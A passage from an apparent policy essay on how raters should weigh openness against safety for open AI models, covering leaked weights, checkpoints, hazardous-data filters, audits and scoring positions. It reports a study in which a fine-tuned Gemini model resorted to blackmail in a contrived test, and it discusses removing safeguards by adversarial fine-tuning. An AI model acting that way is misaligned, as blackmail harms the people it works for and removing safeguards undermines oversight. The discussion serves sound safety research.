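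Closed weights can also leak, and *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 70-billion-weight Mistral model that an early customer leaked. This weakens the contrast between open and closed models a little, but a developer can try to prevent leaks, and most closed models haven't leaked. A developer could also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, to learn more before committing to a full release.

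Training code is harder to judge because its value depends on who has it. In October 2026 Ai2 introduced Olmo-core 3, an open training system for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Someone who wants gpt-oss to write scam messages has no use for this system, since ordinary fine-tuning tools are enough. It might save a laboratory with thousands of processors months of engineering, whether the laboratory's purposes are good or bad.

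Publishing earlier checkpoints usually adds little risk. An early checkpoint may lack the refusals that the developer trained in later, but someone who wants to misuse the model can remove those from the final weights. The exception is a model from which the developer tried to erase dangerous knowledge late in training, because an earlier checkpoint would still contain that knowledge.

Auditors gain more from checkpoints if they can also afford to train models themselves, because they can then change one part of the training and see the effect. According to Ai2, pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, and training the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. Ai2 also predicted the largest model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points from the four smaller models. Small experiments may therefore predict ordinary abilities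 in somewhat larger models fairly well, but dangerous abilities may not appear in models this small.

Developers are particularly reluctant to publish their safety evaluations. Eiras and colleagues surveyed 40 language models and found that the code and data for safety evaluation were much less open than weights and inference code. Publishing evaluation code and data lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but it can also spoil the tests, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. Some questions, such as those about making a weapon, may also be hazardous in themselves. A sensible compromise is to publish the code and results but share some of the questions only with trusted testers.

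Documentation has the best balance of benefit and risk of the six. It helps a misuser very little, since methods for removing safeguards are already public, and a small omission can make an auditor's work much harder. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often leave out how much data a developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering took, so nobody can precisely compare methods that worked with those that didn't.

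### Audits that open data made possible

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used Ai2's open post-training material to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers and can pick up habits the developer never intended. According to Ai2, Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behavior, traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the training's broader gains. If Ai2 had released only the final weights, Goodfire could have observed the behavior but would not have had the examples to search.

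Ai2 has an obvious interest in publicizing that result. A study by Google DeepMind researchers is more independent, and its findings are less clear-cut. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's closed Gemini model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, here written by another model, the teacher. The resulting model had three traits that other models lacked: it expressed negative emotions, became confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

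Engels and Nanda compared Gemini's post-training with Olmo's to find the sources of date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion. The date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not, so the cause wasn't confined to a few bad examples. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data let the traits survive filtering. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher, and they are less sure of its cause.

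In this case, Ai2's openness helped people who were studying a competitor's model. The case also shows the limits of open data. Someone could read every example in a dataset without noticing anything wrong, because the examples that teach a model a behavior may not display it.

Researchers have used Olmo's data to investigate abilities as well as faults. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student, and a co-author traced the model's social reasoning to the text that shaped it. Dialogue-heavy writing about relationships between people had an outsized influence. A similar method could show where a model learned to manipulate people, though this study wasn't a safety audit.

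People outside OpenAI can't trace the behavior of gpt-oss to its training data in this way. They can find bad behavior, and perhaps retrain the model, but they have to guess which data was responsible.

### Whether to publish a filter for hazardous text

Training data is the hardest component to judge because removing some of it before training can make open weights safer. The UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this by filtering harmful material out of a model's pretraining data, then attacking the model with adversarial fine-tuning, which tries to make it harmful. The institute reports that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting the attack as defenses added after training, without a significant loss in performance.

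The likely reason is that a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to get past the refusals, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning. According to Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training but also removed many harmless documents.

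Filtering gives only partial protection. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. OpenAI's researchers also found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Studies so far suggest that filters work better for a whole field of science than for a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity.

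If retraining is this easy, an attacker's main remaining difficulty may be finding suitable text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. Some of what a developer could publish to prove that its filter worked would make the text easier to find.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can verify | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the filter and its error rates | Very little without trusting the developer | Very little |
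| The text that remained after filtering | Whether the filter missed anything hazardous | Whatever the filter missed |
| The filter itself | Whether it works as described | A tool for collecting hazardous text |
| The removed text | Whether the filter threw out harmless documents | A ready-made training set |

Publishing the text that the filter removed looks like a mistake. It mostly helps people check whether the filter was too strict, which affects the model's quality more than its safety. The harmless documents in it would make it less useful to an attacker, but it would still be far less text to search than the web.

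Whether to release the filter itself is harder to decide. Anyone could run it on a public archive of the web and keep the documents it flags, recovering much of what the developer removed. But other developers, including small ones that can't afford to build a filter, could use it to make their own models safer. If hazardous text is easy to find anyway, publishing the filter probably does more good than harm. If it isn't, the developer should give the filter only to auditors and other developers it trusts.

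The text that remained after filtering is the most useful thing to publish, because others can use it to check a claim that the dataset contains no hazardous material. Publishing it also carries some risk. Suppose Ai2 had removed hazardous text while reducing its 9 trillion tokens to the 6 trillion it used for pretraining. If it published both collections, anyone could compare them and recover the removed text, about 3 trillion tokens. Nearly all of that would be ordinary text that Ai2 dropped for other reasons, so an attacker would learn much less from it than from a labeled list.

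Auditors can also check a filter without any of this being made public. They can examine the removed text under a confidentiality agreement, or test the finished weights for the missing knowledge and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore it. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it excluded certain data without revealing the rest, but Casper and colleagues say this currently takes far too much computation for training runs with trillions of pieces of data.

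### When further components add risk

One argument for full openness is that once the weights are out, publishing anything else mostly helps auditors. This seems largely right for gpt-oss. If OpenAI published the model's training code and ordinary training data, someone using it for fraud would gain almost nothing, because they already have a working model, but researchers could start looking for the causes of its behavior.

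The argument is weakest when the developer filtered the model's training data well. The weights then lack information an attacker wants, and the removed text could supply it. The more effective the filter, the more dangerous it is to publish that text. A rater who gave points for every released dataset would reward the developer for publishing the removed text and undoing the filter's protection.

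It also becomes weaker as models get larger. In September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released a family of six models called K2 Horizon, the largest with 375 billion weights. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the release included the training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints, which IFM's founder, Eric Xing, said would let researchers reproduce the results. A government or company with enough processors could do the same, and could leave out the safety training or try to build something more capable. The weights alone give people a model at its present level of ability, but the full recipe also helps them make the next one. The risk is negligible for Olmicro but could be serious for a model near the frontier.

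Some data, such as private medical records or images of child sexual abuse, is harmful to publish whatever model it trained.

### Four positions on the score

Most people in this dispute write about whether developers should release models, not how raters should score them, but their views imply different scores for Olmo 3 and gpt-oss.

Eiras and colleagues come closest to saying that more release should raise the score. They treat publishing training and evaluation data as part of responsible release because it lets the community examine a model's abilities, risks and limitations. A longer paper, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks overall, although it counts the inability to recall a model as a net negative. On this view, Olmo 3 should score well above gpt-oss.

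Part of the case Eiras and colleagues made in 2024 is now outdated. They set aside catastrophic risks such as chemical warfare because existing models had such limited capabilities. Casper and colleagues report that developers of closed models have since described those models as approaching critical risk thresholds, and that open-weight models are only about 6 to 12 months behind. In their longer paper, Eiras and colleagues extend the argument to much more capable AI, saying that openness would help more people work on controlling such systems and would stop a few companies from gaining too much power. They concede that the debate about such systems is highly speculative. Their argument doesn't depend on models being weak, but it does require defenders to benefit from a release sooner than attackers do.

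Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, come closest to saying that releasing weights should lower the score. They write that open-weight models have "no undo button" and that a lack of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety. They want advanced models opened only when there is credible evidence that developers can manage the risks. A rater who followed them would penalize only releases without such evidence. OpenAI would get some credit for testing a tampered version of gpt-oss, and Ai2 would have to do the same for a sufficiently capable Olmo, even though it also releases data and checkpoints.

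A flat penalty for any downloadable model would be simpler but hard to defend, because it would treat the smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million weights, the same as a model more than a thousand times its size. Özcan and colleagues themselves object to treating all open-weight models alike, noting that some of the ten most downloaded text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

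The third position ties the score to marginal risk, the extra harm from a release. Smith and colleagues would weigh this alongside absolute risk. Under this position, the penalty for Olmicro would be close to zero. The penalty for gpt-oss would depend on which other models people could download or use in August 2025, and how easy those models were to misuse.

This is the most sensible of the three bases for a penalty, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every developer publishes a model slightly more capable than the last, each release can look harmless while the total risk grows, and nobody can undo the earlier releases. To correct for this, a rater could fix the baseline at a certain date or add an absolute limit. Estimating marginal risk for every model would take far too long, but Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1 percent of the models on Hugging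 Face account for 99 percent of downloads. Starting with those would cover most use, though it could miss an obscure model built for harm.

The last position is that raters should report openness and safety separately. The Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation's AI group do this in practice by leaving safety out of their standards, but neither argues that a safety rater should leave out openness. Participants at a workshop held by Smith and colleagues disagreed over whether openness is enough by itself or depends on governance and use. The second view gives raters a reason to report separate results.

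Openness and safety should also be reported separately because the ranking in a combined score depends on how much each counts. Suppose one developer scores 90 for openness and 50 for safety practices, and another scores 40 and 70. If openness makes up half of the combined score, the first developer wins by 70 to 55. If it makes up a quarter, the second wins by 62.5 to 60. The order changes when openness counts for about 29 percent of the total, and no evidence about either developer could show whether it should count for more or less than that.

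Openness and safety are still connected when they are scored separately. Goodfire's investigation needed Ai2's data, and a test of a tampered gpt-oss is informative only because people can download and tamper with gpt-oss. A safety rater could give credit for completed tests and audits, whoever did them, rather than for the files that made them possible. Ai2 would then earn safety points when someone used its data to find and fix a fault. Small developers might object that they can't make outsiders take an interest in their models, so the rater could also give them a little credit for inviting an audit and paying for the computing time.
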